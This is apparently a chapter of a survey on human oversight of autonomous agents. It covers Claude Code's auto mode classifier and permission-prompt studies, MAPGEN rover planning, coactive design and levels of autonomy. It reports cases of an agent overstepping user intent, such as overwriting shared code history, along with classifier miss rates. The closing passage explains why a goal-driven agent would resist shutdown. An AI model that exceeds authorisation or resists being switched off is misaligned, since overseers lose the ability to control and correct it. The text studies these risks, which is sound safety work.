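Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit inside the project without a check, since the user can review and undo the edits. The second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, checks the remaining actions, including most commands and any change outside the project. It applies more than twenty default rules against actions such as destroying data, weakening security or sending private code elsewhere, and users can add rules and exceptions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations,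 so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. After a refusal, Claude Code looks for a safer method. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, it returns control to the user, or stops if it is running without a user interface.

These rules are in ordinary language, so they can cover commands nobody listed, but the classifier may misread them. In Anthropic's tests, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary commands from the company's staff and let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

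In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asked Claude Code to "clean up" a proposed change had not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code. Castelfranchi and Falcone described this difficulty with open delegation. A request leaves the method open, and a rule against unauthorised actions doesn't determine how much the request authorised.

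### How people use the settings

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervised Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode became the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

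That is plausible, but there are other possible reasons. An agent that doesn't stop for approval gives its user more opportunity to interrupt. People who disliked giving it more freedom may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session. And many interruptions had little to do with catching errors. About 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% came when Claude Code was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user wanted to take the next step personally.

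The same study examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these estimates, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the records by hand. The agents' owners may also have had safeguards that did not appear in the records.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created at least one allow rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. 5% allowed every such command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad. These could be percentages of all users, in which case almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, or of the rule-writers, in which case about half did. A quarter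 of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

### Approving without reading

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex. The figure alone can't show that, because careful users would approve the same share if 97% of the commands were harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed before starting work, so they don't approve everything. But people can reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of judgement.

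Anthropic got better evidence from a controlled experiment in which 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research firm, did coding work. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran whatever the tester answered. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. Bainbridge's point about monitoring applies here, since the testers had to watch for a rare event among many routine ones.

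The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Of the 116 it missed, people had refused only 6. Asking these testers to confirm everything the classifier allowed would therefore have added very little protection.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would not have harmed them. People might read more carefully when their own files are at risk. This doesn't explain as well why refusals fell over a session, because the testers had just as little to lose at the start. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and the classifier probably handles those better than requests where it is unclear whether the user has consented.

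Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work, and the software may have flagged a different proportion of each group's sessions. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for auto mode than this comparison.

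Anthropic makes auto mode, so it has an interest in these results. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, accepts that asking people to confirm every few steps doesn't keep them safe. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

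### Better rules and fewer questions

The main advantage of policy rules is that people can read them before an agent acts, and software can enforce them whether or not anyone is watching. Learned behavior, like that which led Friday to cancel meetings, is much harder to inspect. People still have to write the rules and answer the questions they trigger.

Ball and Callaghan, presenting their own design for computer-controlled homes, argue that people may lack the time, skill or confidence to write rules. They propose four levels, in which the user writes the rules alone, writes them with suggestions, approves rules that the software has learned, or lets the software learn and apply rules without approval. Claude Code has a similar aid. According to the personal website *Permission prompts*, a command searches a user's past sessions for safe commands that caused repeated prompts and drafts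 a list of allow rules. This removes most of the writing, but the user still has to read the draft. Software that learned from past approvals alone would be risky, because it could create a permanent permission from a hundred prompts that the user approved without reading.

No list of rules covers every case. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* notes that agents often encounter situations their plan didn't cover, some of which only the user can resolve. An agent can therefore be allowed to ask when it is unsure, as well as when a rule requires it. Anthropic's February study found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that it has some awareness of its own uncertainty, though Anthropic acknowledges that it may not stop at the right moments.

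A designer can reduce prompts by saving them for actions that nobody can undo. If fewer than one action in a hundred is irreversible, an agent that recognised those actions could work for long periods without asking anything, and the user might read the few prompts that did appear. The August figures on plans also suggest asking once about a whole course of action before it starts, when the user is still paying attention. The agent may still run commands that fall outside an approved plan, so each command needs some automatic check. For important changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

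Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. This limits what the agent can do without relying on a classifier's judgement or a tired user's attention. But as Anthropic points out, each new ability in a sandbox needs configuring, and a task that requires the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. A programmer who often has to open the sandbox may soon leave it open.

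## MAPGEN: people and a planner scheduling the Mars rovers

Someone who approves an agent's whole plan before it starts may also want to change it. In the mid-1990s, James Allen and George Ferguson's group at the University of Rochester was building programs that let a person and a computer plan transport routes together by talking. *TRAINS-95* (Ferguson, Allen and Miller, 1996) describes a prototype whose user saw a map of North American cities and had to send several trains to given destinations by the fastest routes.

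The group made the program's route planner weak on purpose, so that people would have to help it. It could not find a route of more than four legs unless the user named a city along the way, and it picked at random among the routes it did find. When a request was ambiguous, the program usually guessed and relied on the user to correct it. In one session, the user said "no" to a route and asked to go through Cincinnati instead. The speech recogniser transcribed "no" as "now" and missed "Cincinnati". The resulting request looked like an addition to the plan, but the train had already left Detroit, so the program treated it as a correction. The program had just reported delays in two cities, and it proposed a route that avoided them. The user accepted this route and forgot about Cincinnati.

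The group tested TRAINS-95 on 16 computer science students who had never used it. After a tutorial of under three minutes and some practice, each student solved two problems by speech, two by keyboard, and a fifth by whichever they preferred. The recogniser typically got about 30% of the words wrong, yet speech took 68% as long as typing and produced plans of similar quality. Twelve students chose speech for the last problem. But 7 of the 44 spoken attempts missed their goal, and none of the 36 typed ones did. In three of the seven, the student misread what the program had done and stopped too early. In the other four, the program treated a rejected route as accepted and added the student's corrections to the end of it, so the train overshot.

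The experiment compared two ways of talking to the same program, so it doesn't show whether people plan better with such a program than alone. TRIPS, the group's next system, applied the approach to harder problems, such as evacuating an island before a hurricane. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that traditional planning software played no major role in TRAINS-95, and that they found it hard to see how such software might fit into joint work with a person. NASA needed planning software that could work with people, because it had two rovers on the way to Mars.

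### A new plan every Martian day

Spirit and Opportunity landed in January 2004. Staff on Earth had to write a new plan for each rover every Martian day, which is about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN* describes the software that helped the staff write these plans. Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues had worked on it at NASA's Ames Research Center.

Once the latest data arrived from the rover, the team had 19.5 hours to decide what it should do next and send the commands. Scientists asked for more observations than the rover could make, so that none of its capacity would go unused. A staff member called the Tactical Activity Planner then combined their requests with the engineers' and used MAPGEN to build a schedule. At an approval meeting, scientists and mission specialists criticised the schedule and the Tactical Activity Planner defended it. Once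 they had approved it, staff turned it into low-level commands, checked them and sent them to Mars.

MAPGEN joined two existing programs. APGEN, a plan editor from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), displayed the activities and simulated the whole plan to calculate its use of energy and other resources. By itself, APGEN could report that a plan broke a limit but could not help to fix it. EUROPA, from Ames, could change the plan to satisfy constraints. These came from several places:

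- **The rover's design and safety rules:** A camera may need its heater on beforehand, for example, and the rover can't drive while its arm is moving.
- **The scientists' daily requests:** They might want several measurements of haze in the atmosphere at least 30 minutes apart.
- **The software's own decisions:** When two activities can't overlap, one has to go first, and the software often chose the order arbitrarily.

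People made the judgments that the software could not calculate: which observations the scientists would least mind losing, whether the plan used the rover's resources in a sensible pattern over the day, and how hard the plan would be to turn into commands. The developers considered it infeasible to write all of these judgments down as rules.

### Moving one activity

Suppose a plan has the rover using its arm for an hour from 11:00 and driving for an hour from 12:30, and the drive must end by 14:30. The software has put the arm work first. (The example is illustrative.) EUROPA represents timing rules as limits on the difference between two times. If *a* is the start of the arm work and *d* the start of the drive, then:

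- *d* − *a* ≥ 60 minutes, because the arm work takes an hour and comes first
- *d* ≤ 13:30, because the drive takes an hour and must end by 14:30

Together these constraints mean that the arm work can start no later than 12:30. EUROPA combines all the constraints in a plan in this way to calculate a range of possible start times for every activity. Each time in a range belongs to at least one complete schedule that satisfies the constraints, so a person can pick any one of them and still be able to complete the schedule.

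When the activity planner drags the arm work to a later time, MAPGEN doesn't let her start it after 12:30. She drops it at 12:00, so it now ends at 13:00 and overlaps with a drive scheduled for 12:30. The drive could start at any time from 13:00 to 13:30, and MAPGEN moves it to 13:00 because that is closest to its original time. The haze measurements and everything else stay where they were.

MAPGEN keeps a reference schedule, updates it as the plan changes, and looks for the valid schedule that departs from it least. Bresina and colleagues regard keeping changes small as the key to making automation feel natural. The reference schedule may contain conflicts, so an activity planner could sketch a rough plan and ask the software to make it work.

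She could not use an ordinary move to put the drive before the arm work, because dragging an activity later only pushed the next one later too. MAPGEN's "super-move" let her reorder them by suspending the software's ordering decisions until she had placed the activity.

### Why staff avoided the "plan all" button

MAPGEN also offered automatic planning in three sizes.

| Function | What the software did | How staff used it |
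|---|---|---|
| Plan all | Built a whole plan from the requests | Rarely |
| Plan selected goals | Fitted a chosen group of requests into the existing plan | Often |
| Place selected goals | Fitted one activity in as near as possible to a chosen time | When they wanted finer control |

"Plan all" did well by its developers' standard, producing plans with nearly as many observations as possible. But the plans lacked a structure that people could easily follow, and they ignored preferences that nobody had encoded. The activity planner had to explain the plan at the approval meeting and sign off on it. Early tests had already shown that a fully automated plan was too hard to analyse in the time available.

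Adding a few observations at a time led to a similar plan, but the activity planner had seen each part go in and had adjusted it along the way. This method also gave her a complete plan at almost any moment, which is valuable when planning time may run out. Bresina and colleagues report what they saw during the mission but give no counts, so we don't know what frequency they meant by "rarely".

### When the software refused

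The developers' clearest lesson was that MAPGEN needed to better explain why it would not insert an activity or move one any further. It could produce a "nogood", a minimal set of constraints that can't all hold at once. If the activity planner in the example tried to start the arm work at 13:00, the nogood would be short: the arm work takes an hour, it comes before the drive, and the drive takes an hour and must end by 14:30. In real plans, a nogood could contain hundreds of constraints.

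The nogoods were long partly because people and the software built the plan together. When someone added an activity, the software had already ordered other activities without considering the new one's constraints. The resulting conflict could involve a long chain of those ordering decisions, many of them about small parts of activities that the activity planner never dealt with directly. Staff found nogoods useful for editing the scientists' daily constraints, but during plan building only the developers looked at them, to debug the software.

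The developers later worked on condensing nogoods, for example by replacing the parts of an activity with its total duration. This typically cut them to a tenth of their length. A list of 300 constraints would still have 30 entries, and a condensed entry might be confusing by itself, so they proposed letting people expand it again.

To return control quickly, MAPGEN limited the effort it spent on each activity according to the activity's priority, and rejected any activity it couldn't place within that limit. A rejected activity might still have fit, so someone deciding whether to try again needs to know whether MAPGEN found a conflict or reached the limit.

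Staff also lacked ways to tell the software what they wanted. Scientists could require three images to be between 30 minutes and six hours apart, but could not state a preference for the widest possible spacing. Activity planners sometimes wanted to break a rule temporarily while rearranging the plan, which MAPGEN did not allow. They also wanted to lock part of a plan against changes. The developers thought it would help if planners could ask what would have to be cut to give the arm more time.

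### What the mission gained

SpaceNews reported that mission personnel estimated that using MAPGEN increased the science done by 20% to 40%. The figure came through Kanna Rajan, who led the project, and his team, and the report gave no method for it. MAPGEN made the plans for both rovers, so neither could serve as a comparison. It is also unclear what the staff were counting. If they meant observations, the measure seems incomplete, since they seldom used the function that fit the most observations into a plan.

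MAPGEN plausibly brought some gain, because the scientists always had more requests than the rover could satisfy, and the software relieved people of hours of tedious checking. It took three years and $3.25 million to develop. Bresina (2007), in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations*, reports that the mission was still using MAPGEN after more than two years, and that it influenced the design of M-SLICE, a system for the next rover mission, the Mars Science Laboratory.

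With MAPGEN, people and software shared control over a plan before anything acted on it, so an activity planner could try a change, look at the result and reverse it without affecting anything on Mars. MAPGEN's users had one deadline a day, whereas Friday had to decide while colleagues waited. All their changes went through the software, so its copy of the plan stayed current, unlike 3T's record of the world after someone took over a running robot. The main remaining difficulty was ensuring that the person understood the plan well enough to take responsibility for it.

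### Editing a language-model agent's plan

Many language-model agents now show the user a plan before they start. In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) put the plan in a document that a scientist and an agent could both work on. *Magentic-UI* (2025) lets users change the plan's steps directly or by sending a message. Its developers hypothesised that effort spent on the plan would save effort later and make the agent more likely to succeed.

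The largest of the recent experiments gives that idea mixed support. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied 248 people using an agent for simulated everyday tasks such as paying a credit card bill, booking a flight and setting an alarm. They varied whether people could edit the agent's plan and, separately, whether people could approve or correct each action as the agent carried out the plan. They chose three tasks for which the agent's plan was correct and three for which it was flawed. A flawed plan might, for instance, put two actions into one step, so the agent could leave one out unless the user split the step.

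Involving people helped to repair flawed plans and execution mistakes, but in some tasks it made the plan worse. It also took considerable mental effort and left people less confident in their decisions. It did not improve their judgement of when to trust the agent, which He and colleagues measured by whether people trusted correct plans and results and distrusted incorrect ones. They suggest that a plausible but wrong plan can mislead people. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now an old model. A newer one would probably make fewer mistakes, but they might be harder to spot.

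In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) gave 24 spreadsheet users an agent for Microsoft Excel. Each person did two similar tasks, such as making a household budget and a personal schedule, one with a planning mode and one without it. In the planning mode, the agent asked questions and then proposed up to seven one-sentence steps. The user could edit or reorder the steps, and could choose to run only the first few.

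| Average per task | With planning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Messages spent refining the spreadsheet | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Text generated by the model (tokens) | 11,000 | 17,000 |

The finished spreadsheets had similar features either way, although people preferred the planning mode on nearly every measure of creativity and collaboration. Only 10 of the 24 people changed the first plan, and only 2 edited it directly on the screen, though 14 spoke well of being able to. The agent's questions had more effect. People answered 88 of the 99 questions, and 44% of the requirements they stated came in those answers, while only about 8% came after they had seen a plan. An assistant that asked good questions and showed no plan might therefore have done nearly as well, but the study did not test one.

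The tasks were short, and the researchers demonstrated the planning mode's controls beforehand, which may have influenced people's opinions of it. Kumar and colleagues also work for Microsoft, which has since added the feature to Excel. Still, the contrast with the rover staff makes sense, because an activity planner had to defend every part of the plan in a meeting and could not undo it once the rover had carried it out. Someone making a budget can let the agent build it, look at the result and ask for a change.

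Programmers are in between, since they can undo most edits but may lose hours to a misunderstanding. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers say that a well-structured plan let them stop monitoring their agents, and one describes leaving agents to run "for days without interruption". These are the developers' own accounts. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026), which examined plan files in open-source projects, calls the effect of plans on results the most pressing open question. It suggests comparing changes made with and without a plan by how quickly projects accept them and how often they later reverse them.

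Some of MAPGEN's problems have also recurred in newer systems. A small early study of six users for *Plover* (2026), a system for steering agents that operate graphical interfaces, produced requests to edit one step without regenerating the whole plan and to see clearer summaries of what had changed. MAPGEN's reference schedule addressed the first of these needs. When a language model rewrites a plan from scratch, it may change steps the user had already settled, so the user has to reread the whole plan.

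*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in a low-level detail, such as the wrong account number in a payment. The rover teams checked the commands separately after approving the plan, and JPL still does something similar. According to R&D World, JPL engineers used Claude Code in December 2025 to plan two drives for the Perseverance rover, about 400 metres in total. They estimated that this halved the time needed to plan a route. Before sending anything to Mars, they ran each route through a simulation of the rover that checked more than 500,000 variables.

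## Coactive design and the case against levels of autonomy

MAPGEN's level of autonomy is hard to define because people and software worked on the same parts of a plan. Some researchers who had built adjustable-autonomy systems concluded that much joint work with machines is like this, and that a designer should not begin by asking how much autonomy an agent ought to have. One of them was Jeffrey Bradshaw, whose group had developed KAoS.

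### What teammates need from each other

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) starts from what people need when they work together. They have to agree to work together, often without saying so. They must be able to predict what the others will do and redirect them when conditions change. They also have to maintain "common ground", the knowledge and assumptions they share.

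The agreement includes a duty to warn the others before dropping out. A driver rushing someone to hospital may switch on the hazard lights to warn other drivers that the car will no longer behave as they expect. Maintaining common ground also takes effort. During an army exercise, a brigade commander saw a critical event appear on a large shared display. The display couldn't show him who had noticed it, so he telephoned one of his staff to make sure that person had.

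Machines often fail to give such signals. When ice forms on an aircraft's wings, the automation can compensate for the uneven lift without telling the crew. The crew may notice the problem only when the automation is close to its limit, and then take over too late or unprepared. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues expected it to sound too early in some situations and too late in others. Bainbridge had wanted operators to practise for sudden takeovers, but Klein and colleagues wanted to make takeovers less sudden by having the machine show when it was having difficulty.

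They also saw a drawback in adjustment itself, because an agent that adapts to its user becomes harder to predict, and the user may then hesitate to form habits around it. For example, a competence-aware robot that has learned to go through a door without asking could surprise a supervisor who remembers it stopping there. They thought policy rules help by making the agent more predictable in the cases the rules cover.

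Klein and colleagues reported no experiment of their own. They did not expect machines to become full teammates soon, and they compared the agents they could imagine to a young child or a novice, who takes things literally and misses nuances.

### The objection to dividing up tasks

Matthew Johnson, Bradshaw and others turned these requirements into a design method called coactive design. They first criticized the idea of levels, calling it incomplete and insufficient for designing human-machine teams in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw et al., 2011). *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw et al., 2014) presented the full argument and the method.

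Proponents of coactive design argue that most earlier approaches split a job into tasks and assign each task to a person or a machine. Adjustable autonomy lets the system change these assignments while it runs, but the system then has to work out what to change and when, and the effects on everything else are hard to predict. Assigning tasks this way also hides the need to coordinate, because it assumes one party can do each task alone, when in many tasks both parties contribute at once.

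Johnson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dependency between teammates. A dependency is "hard" if one party can't do the job without the other. For example, a robot that can lift 50 pounds needs help with anything heavier. A "soft" dependency is one where help is optional but makes the work faster or more reliable, as when someone points out a coffee mug that a robot might fail to recognise. They believe that good teams differ from great ones mainly in how they handle soft dependencies. A designer who asks only whether the robot can do the task will overlook them.

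Any help also creates new needs. A blind person relies on a guide dog to find a safe path, but then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. For a robot, Johnson and colleagues group these needs under three headings:

- **Observability:** each party can see the relevant parts of the other's state and of the task.
- **Predictability:** each can rely on what the other will do next.
- **Directability:** each can influence the other, by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

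In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) named observability and directability as the two basic features an automated team player needs. Johnson and colleagues, who also include predictability, warn against maximising all three, since too much information can be as harmful as too little.

The objection applies more to some earlier systems than to others. In a transfer-of-control strategy, either the agent or the person controls the decision at any moment. But 3T let a person steer while the robot avoided obstacles, which is joint work in Johnson's sense. His group had worked on adjustable autonomy for years, and the 2014 paper cites that work. It also cites the 1999 essays on mixed-initiative interaction and describes its two-way model as close to the original meaning of that term.

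### Analysing one task: picking up a hose

The method's main tool is a table for interdependence analysis. The designer lists the parts of a task and the abilities each part requires, then considers different people or machines as the performer, with the others in support. Each is rated by colour. For a performer, green means able, yellow means not fully reliable, orange means partly able and red means unable. For a supporter, green means its help would make the work more efficient, yellow means its help would make the work more reliable, orange means the performer can't manage without its help, and red means it can't help.

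Johnson and colleagues used the table to prepare for the Virtual Robotics Challenge of 2013, the first stage of a DARPA competition for disaster-response robots. Each team remotely operated the same simulated humanoid robot, called Atlas. One task was to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. The analysis of picking up the hose included these parts:

| Part of the task | Robot | Operator | What the team did |
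|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping its balance while stepping | Able | Little help, because of a delay of at least half a second | Worked hard on reliable walking software |
| Recognising the hose | Unable | Able, and finds it easy | Left this to the operator |
| Positioning the hand | Not fully reliable | Not fully reliable | Let either do it, with help from the other |
| Checking the grasp | Unable | Able, with a good view | Built a display that shows the scene from any angle |

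The next step is to work out what each shared part requires. If the operator recognises the hose, the operator needs to see it and the robot needs its location. The team let the operator place a virtual hose on a three-dimensional model of the scene. The robot used the virtual hose's position to plan where to walk and stand. If the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose moved away from the real one on the screen, and the operator could drag it back. The operator did this 34 times in the five hose runs.

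The operator gave 99% of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm, which turned red if the real one could not reach that position. The other 1% controlled individual joints directly, and without that option the team would have failed three of the five runs. A designer who looked only at how often people used each control might have removed the joint controls.

The team's attempt to automate the grasp shows most clearly what the analysis adds. The engineers recorded a successful grasp as a script and had the robot play it back. This failed repeatedly, because the robot could not check its own grasp and the operator no longer had a chance to. The engineers then let the operator step through the script and preview each action, but any failure still meant starting again with a new script. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

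During the five hose runs, the team used about 50 scripts, and half ran without intervention. In an average run, the operator paused scripts nine times and corrected seven actions. Eight scripts still failed across the five runs, and the team recovered from all eight failures. If each script had failed independently at that rate, and any failure had ended the run, the robot would have completed about one run in six.

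These figures come from the designers, who had no version without the coactive features to compare against in competition. They concede that a creative designer could have come up with the same displays and controls without the method, but claim that the method makes such designs repeatable and gives designers criteria for judging them.

### First, second and second

The team from Florida's Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) won the virtual competition with 52 of 60 points. Worcester Polytechnic Institute came second with 39, and TRACLabs, the company that had worked on 3T, was fourth with 30. DARPA had limited communication with the robots to encourage autonomy, but the IHMC team used more bandwidth to keep its operator involved and accepted a small penalty for doing so. Its robot fell 12 times, as often as Worcester's.

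The competition then moved to real robots. IHMC's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC)* (2017), the team's final report, records second place in the trials and again in the June 2015 finals. On the second day of the finals, the robot drove a car, got out, opened a door, crossed cinder blocks, climbed stairs and completed the other tasks in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The team won $1 million for second place.

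The first day had gone less well, with two falls and seven of the eight tasks completed. The robot first fell when it stepped down from a high cinder block and its ankle reached its limit. The team had special walking settings for such steps but did not realise this one needed them. The second fall, on the stairs, had several likely causes, including a programming error, the team's hurry and damage from the first fall. The team fixed the error overnight and deliberately went more slowly the next day.

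The first fall was the kind of failure that coactive design is meant to prevent. The robot's software could have compared the planned step with the ankle's limits and warned the operator. In principle the method covers such help from machine to person, since Johnson and colleagues treat the two as partners that can each make up for the other's weaknesses.

People other than the operator did much of the checking. One operator controlled the robot in the finals, while a co-pilot read out reminders from a checklist of earlier mistakes and two more people planned the run. The fan-out, a measure used for teams of robots, was one-quarter of a robot per person. IHMC collected data on the co-pilot's interventions and concluded that they can prevent many failures. Klein and colleagues had warned that coordination takes time and energy, sometimes too much. Using four people to run one robot may be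 acceptable at a nuclear accident but not for delivering supplies in a hospital.

After the finals, the team gave its robot more autonomy while keeping the operator's ability to step in. The operator could override one small part of an action and leave the rest to the robot. For example, an operator who saw that the robot had planned a bad footstep could pause the robot, move the footstep and let it continue without starting again.

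### How much credit the method deserves

The virtual competition is the best comparison, because every team had the same simulated robot. A lead of 13 points is large, and the recoveries during the hose task suggest that the design contributed to it. But the teams also wrote their own walking software and trained their own operators. IHMC says another "major reason" for its success was that it built its software tools so that a failure in one would not bring down the robot. Its operators also practised several times a day before the finals.

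Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, from a rival team, give more reason for caution in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* They gathered the teams' own accounts of the finals, studied the videos, and found that the best teams using Atlas robots shared control in much the same way. The operator marked targets in the robot's images, the software planned and carried out the walking, and the operator could correct the footsteps. As far as the accounts show, other teams therefore reached a similar division of work without using coactive design.

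The same review found that all six of the top teams made serious operator errors, which led to falls, resets, long delays or failed tasks. Atkeson and colleagues conclude that the operators were the source of the robots' good performance and of many of their failures. On their own robot, software froze the movement when it detected a loss of balance, which gave the operator time to respond. They say this prevented several falls, and the robot finished both days without falling.

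Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) observed the teams and compared their methods in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*. They found better performance among teams that balanced the abilities of operator and robot and combined data from several sensors in displays with different viewpoints. In a later report from Boston Engineering (2022), the same group attributed success to technique, training, simulating actions before carrying them out, and combining sensor data. Both findings fit the design of the IHMC interface, but they are correlations among a small number of teams, and a well-organised team may have had good displays, thorough training and reliable software together.

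The competition is therefore good evidence for letting people see and correct what a robot is about to do, but much weaker evidence that designers need the table of colours to do this. The competition also had an attentive operator at all times. Johnson's method can show that a robot needs help recognising a hose, but it gives no way to calculate how long the robot should wait if nobody answers. According to Johnson and colleagues, Fong's collaborative control, on which the method builds, let the robot decide for itself if the operator took too long.

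The Robot Report described the IHMC approach as a "sliding scale of autonomy" that let a person take over when the robot seemed stuck. That description is partly right, although Johnson and colleagues had set out to replace the idea of such a scale. Their operator left the robot largely to itself on flat ground and became more involved on difficult ground, but could do so gradually, without a major change of mode.

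### The dispute over levels

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens had already made the 1978 scale more flexible in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They divided a machine's work into four functions, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. If a manager is running late, her assistant might track her location and predict her arrival without help, let her choose what to do, and then notify everyone automatically.

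This answers the complaint that one number can't describe a whole system. It does not fully answer Johnson's objection, because the designer still divides each function between the two parties. When the operator and the robot both helped position the hand on the hose, a level of autonomy could describe who moved the hand but not whether the operator could see that the grasp was failing.

A task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, went further in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) and recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. It thought the levels drew attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together. It also thought they implied that a vehicle would stay at one level for a whole mission. The task force proposed examining how work is divided among people and machines at different ranks, how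 that division changes over a mission, and the benefits and drawbacks of each choice. The report prompted Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues to write *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, which examines common misconceptions about autonomy.

Defenders of levels had experimental results on their side. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved performance when it worked and tended to reduce people's workload. But it also made people less aware of the situation, and they performed worse when it failed. The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions.

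Bainbridge had described this problem in 1983, and there was now experimental evidence for it. The evidence also gives designers a practical reason to keep levels, because the amount of automation helps predict what happens when a person has to take over. Even designers who reject levels still have to decide how much the machine will do. Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness, defended levels in *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* (2018).

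The result may not hold everywhere. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning did not find the expected trade-off among licensed operators in a nuclear power plant simulator. Trained professionals with full control-room displays may keep track of an automated process better than participants in a simpler laboratory task.

The two sides disagree partly because they study different things. The meta-analysis is about what happens as a machine does more, while coactive design is about what people can see and change as the machine works. The failed hose script fits both accounts, because automating the grasp also removed the operator's chance to check it. An experiment that varied the amount of automation and the quality of the display separately would show how much of the lost awareness a better display can restore. If a better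 display restored nearly all of it, the level of automation would matter much less.

### From adjustable autonomy to teaming

Researchers gradually renamed the subject. The 2004 paper used the term "team players", and by 2011 Johnson and colleagues were listing adjustable autonomy and mixed-initiative interaction among older approaches to making machines more like teammates. "Human-autonomy teaming" later became a common label. In *No AI Is an Island*, Johnson and Vera (2019) extended the argument to artificial intelligence in general, saying that developers should consider teamwork when deciding which abilities to build and how.

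The 1978 scale of ten levels helped define the field under its new label, even though the field's founders had partly been trying to move away from it. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues (2022) reviewed 76 empirical studies and used the scale to distinguish teammates from tools, counting a program as a teammate only if it had at least partial autonomy.

Levels returned more openly with language-model agents. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five, each named after the user's role:

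| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences when the agent asks |
| 4 | Approver | Decides only in risky or specified cases, or when the agent is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can stop the agent in an emergency |

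Naming the levels after the user's role addresses part of the Defense Science Board's complaint, because it draws attention to the person. Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a designer's choice, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent can be at level 1 if its developer makes it wait for instructions, and a coding agent can change level when its user changes the permission settings.

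But a role describes what the user is supposed to do, and the user may not be able to do it. The testers in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts all acted as approvers, and most missed the dangerous command. An observer with a stop button may also be unable to stop the agent in time if its log is too long to read or the damage takes only a second. To find such problems, a designer would have to ask Johnson's questions about each role: what the person can see, what they can predict, and whether they can still change the outcome.

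## The off-switch game: whether an agent accepts an override

A stop button is useful only if the agent stops when someone presses it. The designers of the earlier systems assumed it would. KAoS had guards that could block a faulty agent, but a faulty agent has no incentive to resist them.

The assumption was safe for those programs. Friday's planner chose from a fixed list of actions that did not include ignoring the user's answer. AI safety researchers asked what would happen with an agent that could find options its designers had not listed. Such an agent could have a reason to avoid being switched off even without an instinct for self-preservation. If its goal is to deliver coffee, being switched off on the way would prevent the delivery, so it does better by that goal if it keeps running.

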